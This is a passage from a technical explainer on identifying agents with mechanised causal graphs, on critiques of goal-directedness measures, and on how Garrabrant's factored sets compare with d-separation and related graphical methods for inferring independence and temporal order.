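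3. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the first in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its parents.

The method finds every decision D because the agent responds when the rule for one of its utilities U changes. As in the earlier proof for instrumental control, the experimenter makes each variable on a path from D to U copy the one before it, and the agent chooses D = 1. If the experimenter then reverses the rule for U, the agent switches to D = 0, which reveals an arrow from mech(U) to mech(D). This response does not depend on anything downstream of U. It disappears if D's children do not depend on D, because all decision rules are then equally good. The edge is therefore terminal. Conversely, if W is not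 a utility and its children do not depend on it, its mechanism cannot affect any agent's utility, so no agent has a reason to respond.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and give two cases that break it. In the first, an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe. The two share a utility, and Algorithm 2 wrongly treats them as a single agent. In the second, agent 1's decision affects only agent 2's utility, while agent 2's decision affects both utilities. Agent 1's decision rule can still influence its own utility, because agent 2 adapts its rule in response. But no directed path leads from agent 1's decision to agent 1's utility, and Algorithm 2 wrongly labels that decision and that utility as chance nodes.

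The second assumption is at least as demanding for trained systems, because training would have to produce an optimal policy after every intervention, and it rarely produces one. Without the full assumptions, Algorithm 2 still finds a decision if the variables include something the agent is trying to influence and the available interventions change both what is optimal and what the agent does. But it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

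### Two corrected diagrams

In the paper's worked examples, Kenton and colleagues reason out what the experiments would show. One example is an *actor–critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward of each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's goal is to predict accurately.

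In 2019 Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward is on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility, so by the usual criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. Algorithms 1 and 2 identify the actor as a second agent, so the single-agent criterion does not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the two components as one agent does show the incentives.

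The other example is the recommender whose designers reward it for predicted clicks so that it has no incentive to change its users' opinions. The prediction model may come from data on past users. Suppose, with the earlier illustrative figures, that these users saw polarising posts. If the posts polarised them, the data show 8 clicks on polarising posts, more than the 5 on calm ones, so the recommender chooses polarising posts. If the users had stayed moderate, the data would show 3 clicks on polarising posts, and the recommender would choose calm ones. Its policy therefore depends on how users' opinions respond to posts, although the influence diagram shows no such incentive.

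In the mechanised graph, this appears as an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, which in turn has an arrow to the decision rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone changes a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, like the miswired thermostat described earlier, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

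The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy with frozen parameters will generally keep acting as before if someone reverses the effects of its actions. Training in the reversed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent while the frozen policy usually is not. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. It complicates safety testing, though, since an outside evaluator often has access to the finished system but cannot repeat its training.

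Some systems can still adapt after they are built. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which uses a similar test and also excludes thermostats, gives the example of advanced robotic grippers that adjust when one of their parts becomes less responsive. In comments on the forum post *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper of the same name, suggests the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. In Everitt's view, a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, because the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world.

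### What counts as a mechanism

Everitt was replying to Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, who argued that the method is not a full procedure for identifying agents. The method takes the division into object-level and mechanism variables as given, and for a physical system such as an ant or a reflex, it is unclear what counts as a policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the objection with a mouse that sees where the cheese is and moves towards it. Algorithms 1 and 2 find no agent when the cheese's position, the mouse's move and the outcome are all object-level variables, but they do find one when the modeller represents essentially the same causal structure with mechanism variables. MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.

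Everitt replied to Carey that repetition naturally separates mechanisms, which stay the same between repetitions, from object-level variables, which vary. An appendix to the 2022 paper illustrates this with an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine, X, and receives a reward, U. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. If we leave out the first round's choice and reward, and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, we get an arrow from mech(U) to mech(X). Roman Leventov objected, in the longer thread under *discovering agents*, that a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event. An object-level variable would then affect a mechanism, which Algorithm 1 rejects as an error.

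As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of Algorithms 1 and 2 on a trained system. One obstacle is the number of experiments. Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but that counts only pairs of variables. To rule out an arrow, Algorithm 1 must try every setting of the remaining variables. With 20 two-valued variables, for example, that is 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings per pair, though a more efficient discovery method could reduce the number. For a frozen policy, each new setting of the mechanisms could also require another training run. Everitt accepts that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He values the work mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which makes informal arguments about agents more precise.

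### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more general criticism in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the 2022 algorithms. This measure is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that can see the cheese and always moves towards it scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

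Rajcic and Søgaard consider cases in which random behaviour is as good as any other: there is no cheese, a stone replaces the mouse, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every policy has the same expected utility, the measure gives a score of zero. They point out that when there is no cheese, every behaviour gets the same score, so the measure does not distinguish an interested mouse from an indifferent one.

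The causal definition does better here because it also covers situations that have not occurred. An experimenter could add some cheese, or remove the black hole from one side, and see whether the mouse's decision rule changes. The stone would not respond to any such change. (Neither paper applies the definition to these cases.) But a paralysed mouse would not respond either, however much it wanted the cheese.

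*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this confusion between inability and indifference. It uses subtasks to infer a model's capabilities, then measures how far the model uses them towards a goal it has been given. Most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole.

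Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and it may want it now or later. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread, but each new distinction needs another variable. The choice of variables also affects which ones are labelled as decisions and utilities. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes it the utility.

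Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the models become intractable once agents reason about each other, as when two mice compete for the same cheese. Mechanised graphs can represent this because they allow loops between decision rules. However, the theorem then assumes that both mice play an equilibrium, and it does not make that equilibrium easier to find.

Finally, they doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, and it concerns a network's weights rather than its internal activity during a task.

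Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes. They could decode from its internal activations a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, as well as plans several steps ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance.

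The same model also moved towards objects that only looked like goals. When a maze contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. These results show that a trained model can represent a goal it has been told to pursue, but not that researchers could discover an unknown goal in the same way. The experiments also differ from Algorithm 1 because they changed the layout the model could see rather than what its moves did.

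The two sides disagree less about the central claim than the critique's title suggests. Kenton and colleagues already state that the labels depend on the choice of variables, and the abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, limits the claim to discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any judgement about agency depends on where we draw the system's boundary, which causal variables we use, and what we count as a goal and as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could count as having the goal of doing so. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions explicit.

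A result that depends on a choice of variables can still be objective once that choice is made. For example, whether the mouse changes its decision rule when the cheese moves is a matter of fact. It is still unclear how to choose the variables and how much the choice matters. Kenton expects that merging variables will rarely change whether a system contains any agents, though it may change how many there are, but has no results to support this. Abel and colleagues hold that in some cases an agent appears under one plausible set of variables but not under another. They suggest choosing the description that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, but leave open whether that principle is defensible.

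## Where factored sets agree with d-separation and where they go further

For variables that are nodes of a causal graph, orthogonality and d-separation always agree. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by converting any DAG into a factored set. The two can disagree when some variables are deterministic functions of others, which is the case Garrabrant designed factored sets to handle. But researchers who work with graphs have had methods for such variables since 1988, and these handle more cases than the 2024 paper acknowledges.

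### From a graph to a factored set

The conversion creates one factor for each node and each combination of values its parents can have. Each part of the factor corresponds to a value the node could take given that combination. An outcome therefore specifies how every node would respond to every combination of its parents' values. We find the nodes' actual values by starting with the nodes that have no parents and following the arrows.

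For A → B, where both nodes are 0 or 1, there are three factors:

- A itself;
- B₀, the value B takes if A = 0;
- B₁, the value B takes if A = 1.

B₀ and B₁ together describe how B responds to A:

| B₀ | B₁ | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B is always 0 |
| 0 | 1 | B copies A |
| 1 | 0 | B is the opposite of A |
| 1 | 1 | B is always 1 |

Each response can occur with A = 0 or A = 1, which gives eight outcomes. The history of A is {A}. A determines whether B equals B₀ or B₁, so the history of B is {A, B₀, B₁}. A is therefore strictly before B.

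The earlier example of a noisy copy needed only two factors, A and an error bit R, because errors were equally likely for both values of A. Suppose B = 1 has probability 0.1 when A = 0 and 0.7 when A = 1. The error rate is then 0.1 when A = 0 and 0.3 when A = 1, so R depends on A and cannot be a factor. With three factors, we give B₀ = 1 a probability of 0.1 and B₁ = 1 a probability of 0.7.

Larger graphs need many more outcomes. In the earlier graph of rain, sprinkler, wet path and fall, Rain and Sprinkler have one factor each, Wet has four and Fall has two. These eight two-valued factors make 256 outcomes, but the four variables have only 16 observable combinations.

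### What the conversion preserves

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about the converted graph:

- A distribution factorises over the graph exactly when some distribution that makes the factors independent produces it.
- L d-separates J from K exactly when J and K are orthogonal given L, for any sets of nodes J, K and L.
- One node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it.

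The second result follows from the first and the theorems on d-separation and orthogonality. According to these theorems, d-separation in a graph and orthogonality in a factored set each hold exactly when the corresponding independence holds in every distribution that the structure allows. The first result shows that the graph and the factored set it is converted to allow the same distributions over the nodes.

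For the third result, the history of a node consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. In the rain example, Rain's history has one factor, Wet's has six and Fall's has all eight.

So for the nodes of a graph, orthogonality is equivalent to d-separation, and converting the graph to a factored set cannot reveal independences between nodes that d-separation missed. For the two coins and their sum, X → S ← Y, the conversion gives S four factors with three parts each, which makes 2 × 2 × 3⁴ = 324 outcomes, compared with four in the original space. In most of the 324, S does not respond to the coins as a sum would, because the graph specifies only that S may depend on X and Y. Factored sets gain their advantage from the four-outcome space, where S is the sum by definition.

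### An independence that no data can test

The conversion makes B₀ and B₁ separate factors, which assumes that they are independent. Data on A and B cannot test this assumption, because each case reveals only B₀ or B₁, depending on A. With the figures above, independence implies that B copies A with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Without that assumption, the same data are consistent with any probability from 0.6 to 0.7.

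The difference matters for counterfactuals. In the earlier asbestos example, the cancer rates left the probability that Ted would have stayed healthy without exposure anywhere from about 0.45 to 1. If a person's response without exposure is independent of their response with it, Ted's cancer tells us nothing about how he would have fared unexposed, so the probability is 0.94, the same as for unexposed people in general. The conversion would give a court a precise answer that comes entirely from an untestable assumption. (This application is illustrative.)

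The agreement with d-separation does not need that assumption. We could instead merge B₀ and B₁ into a single factor with four parts, one for each response in the table, and do the same for every other node. The responses could then have any joint distribution, but the possible distributions over A and B would stay the same. By the fundamental theorem, so would every orthogonality between observed variables. (This variant is a consequence of the theorems and does not appear in the 2024 paper.)

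### Two coins, their sum and a noisy copy

Let T be a noisy copy of the sum S. T equals S with probability 0.8 and each of the other two possible values with probability 0.1. As factors, take X, Y and a three-part error E, which gives 12 outcomes. (The figures are illustrative. Garrabrant and colleagues use the mean of several variables, which carries the same information as their sum.)

Three facts hold:

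1. *T is independent of the coins given S.* Once we know S, T depends only on E.
2. *T is independent of S given the coins.* The coins fix S, so S has nothing more to reveal.
3. *T is not independent of S.* The probability that T = 2 is 0.275 overall, but 0.8 if S = 2.

Orthogonality agrees with d-separation in all three cases. Given S = 1, the history of the coins is {X, Y} and the history of T is {E}. Given both coins, the history of S is empty. With no conditioning, the histories of S and T both contain X and Y.

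No DAG can match them, because d-separation obeys a rule called *intersection*. By this rule, if S d-separates T from the coins, and the coins d-separate T from S, then T is d-separated from all three variables without conditioning on anything.

To see why, suppose a path from T to one of the three is open when we condition on nothing. The path then has no colliders, and neither does the part of it from T to the first of the three variables it reaches. If that variable is S, this shorter path does not pass through either coin, so conditioning on the coins leaves it open. This contradicts the assumption that the coins d-separate T from S. If that variable is a coin, the same argument contradicts the other assumption.

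A DAG that matched the first two facts would therefore make T independent of S, which contradicts the third.

The rule does not hold for every probability distribution. The first two facts imply P(t | x, y) = P(t | s) for every combination of x, y and s that can occur. If all combinations could occur, we could hold the coins fixed and vary s, so T could not depend on S. But each pair of coin results occurs with only one sum, so this argument fails. Geiger and Pearl (1990), in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks*, note that intersection holds for every strictly positive distribution and can fail for others, for example when three variables are always equal.

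A defender of graphs could remove the obstacle by introducing an error into S's count of the coins once in a thousand tosses, which would make every combination possible. However, S would no longer be the sum, and it would carry a little information about T even given the coins.

### Which rules each notion obeys

Intersection is one of six rules that researchers use to compare notions of independence. Below, A ⊥ B | Z means A is independent of B given Z, in whichever sense the column specifies.

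| Rule | Content | Probability | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A ⊥ B \| Z implies B ⊥ A \| Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | A ⊥ (B, C) \| Z implies A ⊥ B \| Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | A ⊥ (B, C) \| Z implies A ⊥ C \| (B, Z) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | A ⊥ B \| Z and A ⊥ C \| (B, Z) imply A ⊥ (B, C) \| Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | A ⊥ B \| (C, Z) and A ⊥ C \| (B, Z) imply A ⊥ (B, C) \| Z | no | yes | no |
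| Composition | A ⊥ B \| Z and A ⊥ C \| Z imply A ⊥ (B, C) \| Z | no | yes | yes |

A relation that obeys the first four rules is a *semigraphoid*, and one that also obeys intersection is a *graphoid*. "No" means that the rule can fail, though it may hold in particular cases.

Composition fails for two fair coins and the variable M, which records whether they match. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, describes a contest with a prize for matching coins. A contestant who sees only one coin learns nothing about whether they won, but one who sees both knows the result. Orthogonality avoids this failure because M is not orthogonal to either coin. In general, the history of a combined variable (B, C) is the union of the histories of B and C, so if A's history shares no factor with either, it shares none with the history of the pair.

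Orthogonality therefore differs from probability on one rule, while d-separation differs from it on two. Garrabrant and colleagues count this in favour of orthogonality, but the number of matching rules is only a rough guide, because Geiger and Pearl cite results suggesting that no finite list of rules captures everything about conditional independence.

### Perfect maps

A factored set is a *perfect map* of a distribution, for a chosen list of variables, if the orthogonalities among those variables match their independences exactly. If a DAG is a perfect map, the factored set it converts to is one too. The reverse is false, as the coins and their sum show.

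The formal proof in the 2024 paper uses a smaller example. One factor is a number from {0, 1, 2}, and a second variable indicates whether the number is above zero. Given the number, the second variable has only one possible value, so it is independent of itself. No graph can represent this independence, because a node can be separated from itself only by conditioning on it. But d-separation usually applies only to sets with no nodes in common, so a critic could dismiss the example as a matter of convention. The sum is better evidence because it doesn't rely on a variable being independent of itself.

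Factored sets cannot match every distribution either. For two fair coins and M, the independences violate composition, and orthogonality always obeys it. So neither a DAG nor a factored set can be a perfect map of all three variables. (This follows from the table, though the 2024 paper does not draw the conclusion.)

*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) reports a more general limit. Thomas Verma showed that no scheme can represent every possible pattern of independence if its storage grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Geiger found that a collection of DAGs can represent any distribution perfectly, but the number required is exponential on average. Geiger and Pearl accept graphs that omit some independences, provided that every independence a graph shows holds in the distribution.

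### D-separation with a capital D

In 1990 Geiger, Verma and Pearl introduced *D-separation*, which extends d-separation to graphs with deterministic nodes. Garrabrant and colleagues state that it does not cover their example. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, gives a definition that allows us to check:

1. Mark every node that is a deterministic function of its parents.
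2. Start with the conditioning set. Add any marked node whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until there are no more to add.
3. Apply ordinary d-separation given the enlarged set. A path is blocked if either of its end nodes is in that set.

Mooij proves that this is equivalent to the 1990 definition, and credits the AI coding agent Claude Code with noticing the equivalence.

In the coin graph, S is the only marked node. If we condition on X and Y, both parents of S are in the conditioning set, so we add S. This blocks the path S → T, because S is one of its end nodes. The paths through the coins are also blocked. The coins therefore D-separate S from T, so the 2024 paper's claim about this example is wrong under Mooij's definition.

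Other accounts agree. ID-separation, a 1988 forerunner that Geiger and Pearl describe in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, blocks a path if the conditioning set determines any node on it. Shachter likewise requires every node on an open path, except colliders, to be undetermined, and counts a single node as a path. The 2024 claim would make sense if only the nodes between a path's endpoints counted, since S → T has none, but none of these definitions exempts the endpoints.

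We can also check the result with two procedures from this literature. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) redraws the graph. If a deterministic node is not in the conditioning set, the method replaces each of its arrows to a child with arrows from the node's parents to that child. Here, S → T becomes X → T and Y → T, and conditioning on the coins then blocks every path between S and T.

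Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm instead sends an imaginary ball through the graph. The ball starts at T and reaches S from below. Because S is deterministic, the ball cannot bounce back down and can only continue up to the coins, which stop it because we have observed them. The ball therefore never travels down from S, so the algorithm classifies S as irrelevant to T.

For these four variables, D-separation and orthogonality agree on every question about separate sets of variables. Both obey composition and decomposition, so it is enough to check each pair under each possible conditioning set. D-separation also fails intersection, just as orthogonality does. The table of rules therefore separates orthogonality from d-separation, but not from D-separation. (These comparisons are derivations from the definitions and do not appear in either paper.)

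### When a function runs backwards

D-separation does miss some independences, but for a different reason. Add to the two coins a noisy copy of the first one, W, which is right with probability 0.8. The graph is W ← X → M ← Y, and M is deterministic. M carries the same information as the exclusive or of the coins, written X xor Y. (The example is illustrative.)

M and Y determine X, which equals Y when the coins match and is the opposite of Y otherwise. X is therefore independent of W given M and Y, whatever the biases of the coins.

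D-separation does not find this. M and Y are already in the conditioning set, but X has no parents, so the second step never adds it and the path X → W stays open.

In the factored set, the factors are X, Y and the error bit for W. Given any values of M and Y, only one value of X remains, so the history of X given M and Y is empty, and X and W are orthogonal given M and Y. The 2024 paper's broader claim that some variables are independent but not D-separated is therefore correct, even though the paper's own example does not show it.

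This is consistent with the completeness of D-separation. By the theorem Shachter states, D-separation finds every independence that holds in all distributions with the given graph and deterministic nodes. The graph specifies that M is a function of the coins, but not which function. If M instead indicated whether both coins show heads, then M = 0 and Y = 0 would leave X uncertain, and W would still carry information about it. D-separation has to be valid for both functions, so it cannot be used to conclude that X and W are independent.

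As with matches, two coins determine their sum, and the sum and one coin determine the other coin. D-separation uses only the first of these facts. Orthogonality captures both because a factored set specifies every variable as an exact function of the outcome.

That extra information makes a factored set harder to check and to specify. Thirty binary factors give more than a billion outcomes, and a direct check of conditional histories has to consider which of them remain possible under the condition. Bayes-Ball, by contrast, takes time proportional to the size of the graph. If a modeller knows that one variable determines another but not how, D-separation can use that knowledge as it stands, while a factored set needs a specific function or extra factors to cover the alternatives.

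### Separate models for separate levels

*Causal abstraction* avoids deterministic relationships within a single graph by giving each level of description its own causal model and connecting the models with a transformation. For the coins, the detailed model could be X → T ← Y and the rough one S → T, where the transformation adds the values of the two coins to get S.

This works well here because the results 01 and 10 have the same effect on T. The rough model can therefore treat them as one state. If W, the copy of the first coin, were also in the rough model, S = 1 would no longer be enough to predict it. The transformation would show that S leaves out something relevant. (The coin models are illustrative.)

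Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers use several models because a single graph cannot represent both levels faithfully. They want one model in which we can ask about S, T and the individual coins together. However, researchers have already used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, while factored sets lack such a practical record. The 2024 paper mentions that application only as an interest.

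### Mechanisms that have to agree

*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (Richardson, Peters and Halpern, 2025) replaces the DAG with a *directed hypergraph*. Each arrow, called a *hyperarc*, represents one mechanism and can have several sources and targets. A distribution is *compatible* with the hypergraph if we can add independent noise variables, one per mechanism, so that each mechanism's sources and noise determine its targets.

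When the hypergraph comes from a DAG, the compatible distributions are exactly those with the DAG's independences. But a hypergraph can also have two mechanisms with the same target, which must then agree. If two independent coins always landed the same way, neither could be random. Richardson and colleagues use this to represent determinism. If the hypergraph comes from a DAG, adding one hyperarc from a set of variables to a target forces those variables to determine the target. In other hypergraphs, one extra hyperarc may not be enough to do this, because the noise variables of parallel mechanisms can depend on each other once we know the sources.

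The method can therefore express the fact that D-separation missed. In the graph of X, Y, M and W, add a hyperarc from M and Y to X. X now has two mechanisms, one of which uses only its own noise and the other M, Y and separate noise. They can agree in every case only if M and Y determine X. One extra hyperarc is enough here because the original graph is a DAG. (The application to the coins is illustrative.)

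The modeller still has to state each such dependency, whereas in a factored set it follows from the definitions of the variables. The paper also gives no complete separation rule for general hypergraphs, only a necessary condition based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If we add up, over all mechanisms, the uncertainty about each mechanism's targets that remains once we know its sources, the total cannot exceed the entropy of the whole distribution.

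Two fair coins, X and Y, and the variable M illustrate the condition. Suppose three mechanisms form a cycle, from X to Y, from Y to M and from M to X. Each variable leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next, which makes three bits in total. But two of the variables determine the third, so the whole distribution has only two bits, and no such cycle can produce it.

### Bipartite causal models

Mooij's own approach adds nodes for equations. In a *bipartite* graph, every link joins a variable to an equation that contains it. The main example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, after the water level has settled. Three equations then hold:

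1. outflow = inflow;
2. outflow = drain area × √pressure;
3. pressure = gravity × depth.

Inflow, drain area and gravity are inputs from outside the system. An algorithm based on Herbert Simon's 1953 work finds the order in which to solve the equations. The first equation gives the outflow, the second then gives the pressure, and the third the depth.

To read independences off the graph, Mooij defines *B-separation*, which combines the idea behind D-separation with a rule for groups of equations that must be solved together. This lets it handle feedback loops, which DAGs exclude. But it has the same blind spot as D-separation, because an input counts as determined only if we condition on it. Outflow and pressure together fix the drain area, so given both, the true area is independent of a noisy measurement of it. B-separation does not detect this. (The measurement is an illustrative addition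 to the example.)

The equation nodes also show that an instruction such as "set the depth to 0.4" can be ambiguous. Let the inflow be 6, the drain area 2 and gravity 10, in illustrative units. The pressure is then 9 and the depth 0.9. Mooij describes three ways to change the depth, each of which replaces a different equation:

| How the depth becomes 0.4 | Equation replaced | Pressure | Outflow through drain |
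|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub at that height so that it overflows | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outflow | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Seal the tub at that height, completely full | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A structural causal model assigns exactly one equation to each variable, so do(depth = 0.4) could stand for only one of these. Mooij's notation names the equation to replace as well as the variable and its new value.

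We can translate the bathtub into a factored set by letting each of the three inputs take finitely many values and treating them as factors. The outflow then has the history {inflow}, the pressure {inflow, drain area} and the depth all three. Structural time therefore puts outflow before pressure and pressure before depth, which matches Simon's order. After someone cuts the tub, the depth is a constant with an empty history, the pressure has the history {gravity}, and the outflow through the drain has the history {gravity, drain area}. The order of the three variables has reversed. (The translation is illustrative.)

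## Can factored sets infer an order that causal graphs cannot?

In the bathtub example, the order of the variables followed from factors we already knew. Someone with only data must infer the order without knowing the factors. Garrabrant's main example shows how to do this for two binary variables, a case in which the PC algorithm can never infer a direction. The inference relies on a third variable computed from the other two, and a causal graph could include that variable too.

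### Two bits and whether they differ

Let X be a bit that equals 1 with probability 0.3, and let V be an independent bit that equals 1 with probability 0.2. Let Y equal X if V = 0 and the opposite of X if V = 1, so that Y = X xor V. (The probabilities are illustrative, since Garrabrant gives the example without any.) Someone who records only X and Y sees this distribution:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
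|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

The graph X → Y fits these figures if Y differs from X with probability 0.2, whatever the value of X. The graph Y → X fits equally well if X equals 1 with probability 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63 when Y = 1 and 0.06/0.62 ≈ 0.10 when Y = 0. PC links X and Y because they are dependent, but it cannot direct the link.

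The observer can also work out V, because V = 1 exactly when X and Y differ. The probability that V = 1 is 0.14/0.70 = 0.2 if X = 0 and 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 if X = 1, so V is independent of X. But V is not independent of Y, since the probability that V = 1 is about 0.10 if Y = 0 and 0.37 if Y = 1. Garrabrant's inference uses this asymmetry between X and Y.

### Factored-set models and orthogonality databases

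Let Ω be the set of outcomes an observer can tell apart, which here has four members. A *factored-set model* of Ω is a finite factored set together with a function that assigns an outcome in Ω to each of its elements. Several elements can have the same outcome, so a model can contain hidden structure. Through this function, every variable on Ω is also a variable on the factored set, so it has a history there.

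An *orthogonality database* consists of two lists of statements about variables on Ω. The first list contains statements that two variables are orthogonal, possibly given a third, and the second contains statements that they are not. A model fits the database if all these statements are true in it. The database implies that X is before Y if X is before Y in every model that fits it.

To fill in the database from data, we record dependent variables as not orthogonal, which is safe because orthogonal variables are always independent. We also record independent variables as orthogonal, which assumes that their independence is not a coincidence.

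If one model fits the database, infinitely many do, since we can always add factors that have no effect on the outcome. Adding statements to the database can only rule models out, so it never cancels an order that the database already implies, although it may leave no model that fits.

### The proof in four lines

The two-bit example needs only two statements. X and V are orthogonal, and V is not orthogonal to itself, which is a way of stating that V is not constant. Let H(X), H(Y) and H(V) be the histories in any model that fits:

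1. X and V are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(V) have no factor in common.
2. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V). By line 1 it is not in H(V), so it is in H(Y).
3. Y and X together determine V, so by the same argument every factor in H(V) is in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X is strictly before Y.

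Since X is not constant either, V is also strictly before Y. The simplest model that fits has X and V as its factors.

Each of the three bits is the exclusive or of the other two, so their definitions don't determine which comes last. In his summary of the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah describes the method as searching for the one pair of bits that is independent. The remaining bit is then the one derived from those two.

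Most pairs of binary variables contain no such pair of bits. Suppose Y differs from X with probability 0.2 if X = 0 but 0.3 if X = 1. V then depends on X, and no two of the three bits are independent. When all four outcomes are possible, no other pair of non-constant variables can be independent, because each would need two values and all four combinations would have to occur. So the database implies no order between X and Y. Two binary variables are therefore enough to infer an order only if the error rates are exactly equal.

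### A third bit

Garrabrant's second example adds a bit Z, so Ω has eight outcomes. V still records whether X and Y differ. The database contains six statements:

- X and V are orthogonal.
- X and Z are orthogonal given Y.
- V and Z are orthogonal given Y.
- X and Z are not orthogonal.
- V and Z are not orthogonal.
- Z is not orthogonal to itself given Y, so Y does not determine Z.

These imply that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z. The first part follows as before. For the second, conditioning on Y links all the factors in its history, because X and V can no longer vary separately. The history of X given Y is therefore all of H(Y). Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so once Y is known, Z depends only on factors outside H(Y). But without conditioning, Z shares a factor with X. That factor can affect Z only by changing Y, and every other factor in H(Y) can change Y too. H(Z) therefore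 contains all of H(Y), plus at least one more factor because Y does not determine Z.

Garrabrant shows that the database is consistent with a 12-element model. Two of its factors are X and V, and the third has three parts, which set Z to 0, to 1 and to the value of Y. For example, if these parts have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Z matches Y 80% of the time.

### Giving the graph the same variables

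So far the graph has had two variables and the factored set three. If we add V to the graph in the two-bit example, PC finds that X and V are independent but that each is statistically dependent on Y, so it draws X → Y ← V by the collider rule. This works even though Y is a deterministic function of its parents, because the only independence among the three variables is the one the graph implies.

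If there may be hidden common causes, FCI concludes only that Y does not cause X.

| Method | Conclusion about X and Y |
|---|---|
| Graph with X and Y | no direction |
| Graph with X, Y and V, no hidden common causes | X causes Y |
| Graph with X, Y and V, hidden common causes allowed | Y does not cause X |
| Factored set | X is strictly before Y |

Factored-set models also allow hidden structure, yet they support a definite order. The reason is line 2 of the proof. Suppose that some of the randomness behind X did not reach Y. It could not reach V either, since X and V are orthogonal. X could then change while Y and V stayed the same, which is impossible if Y and V determine X. All the randomness behind X must therefore also be behind Y. (Whether that makes X a cause of Y is a separate question.)

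The earlier example of the wet path shows what happens without determinism, since the path and the sprinkler together do not determine whether it rained. If a hidden weather system brought both rain and dew, the rain could also have some randomness of its own that never affected the path. A model like this can fit all the orthogonality data, so the factored set does not imply that rain is before the wet path. It does imply that the wet path is not before the rain, because the path shares a factor with the sprinkler and the rain does not. FCI reaches essentially the same conclusion. (These comparisons are derivations from the definitions.)

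Factored sets therefore improve on causal graphs in two ways. First, they consider every partition, which brings in V, and neither method can infer an order without V. With V, Pearl's method infers the same order if there are no hidden common causes. Second, if there may be hidden common causes, determinism alone justifies the step from "Y does not cause X" to "X is before Y".

Adding V to the graph is easy but not obvious. Someone who calculated V from X and Y probably wouldn't consider an arrow from V to Y. Factored sets treat V like any other variable, so the question of whether it is independent of X arises automatically.

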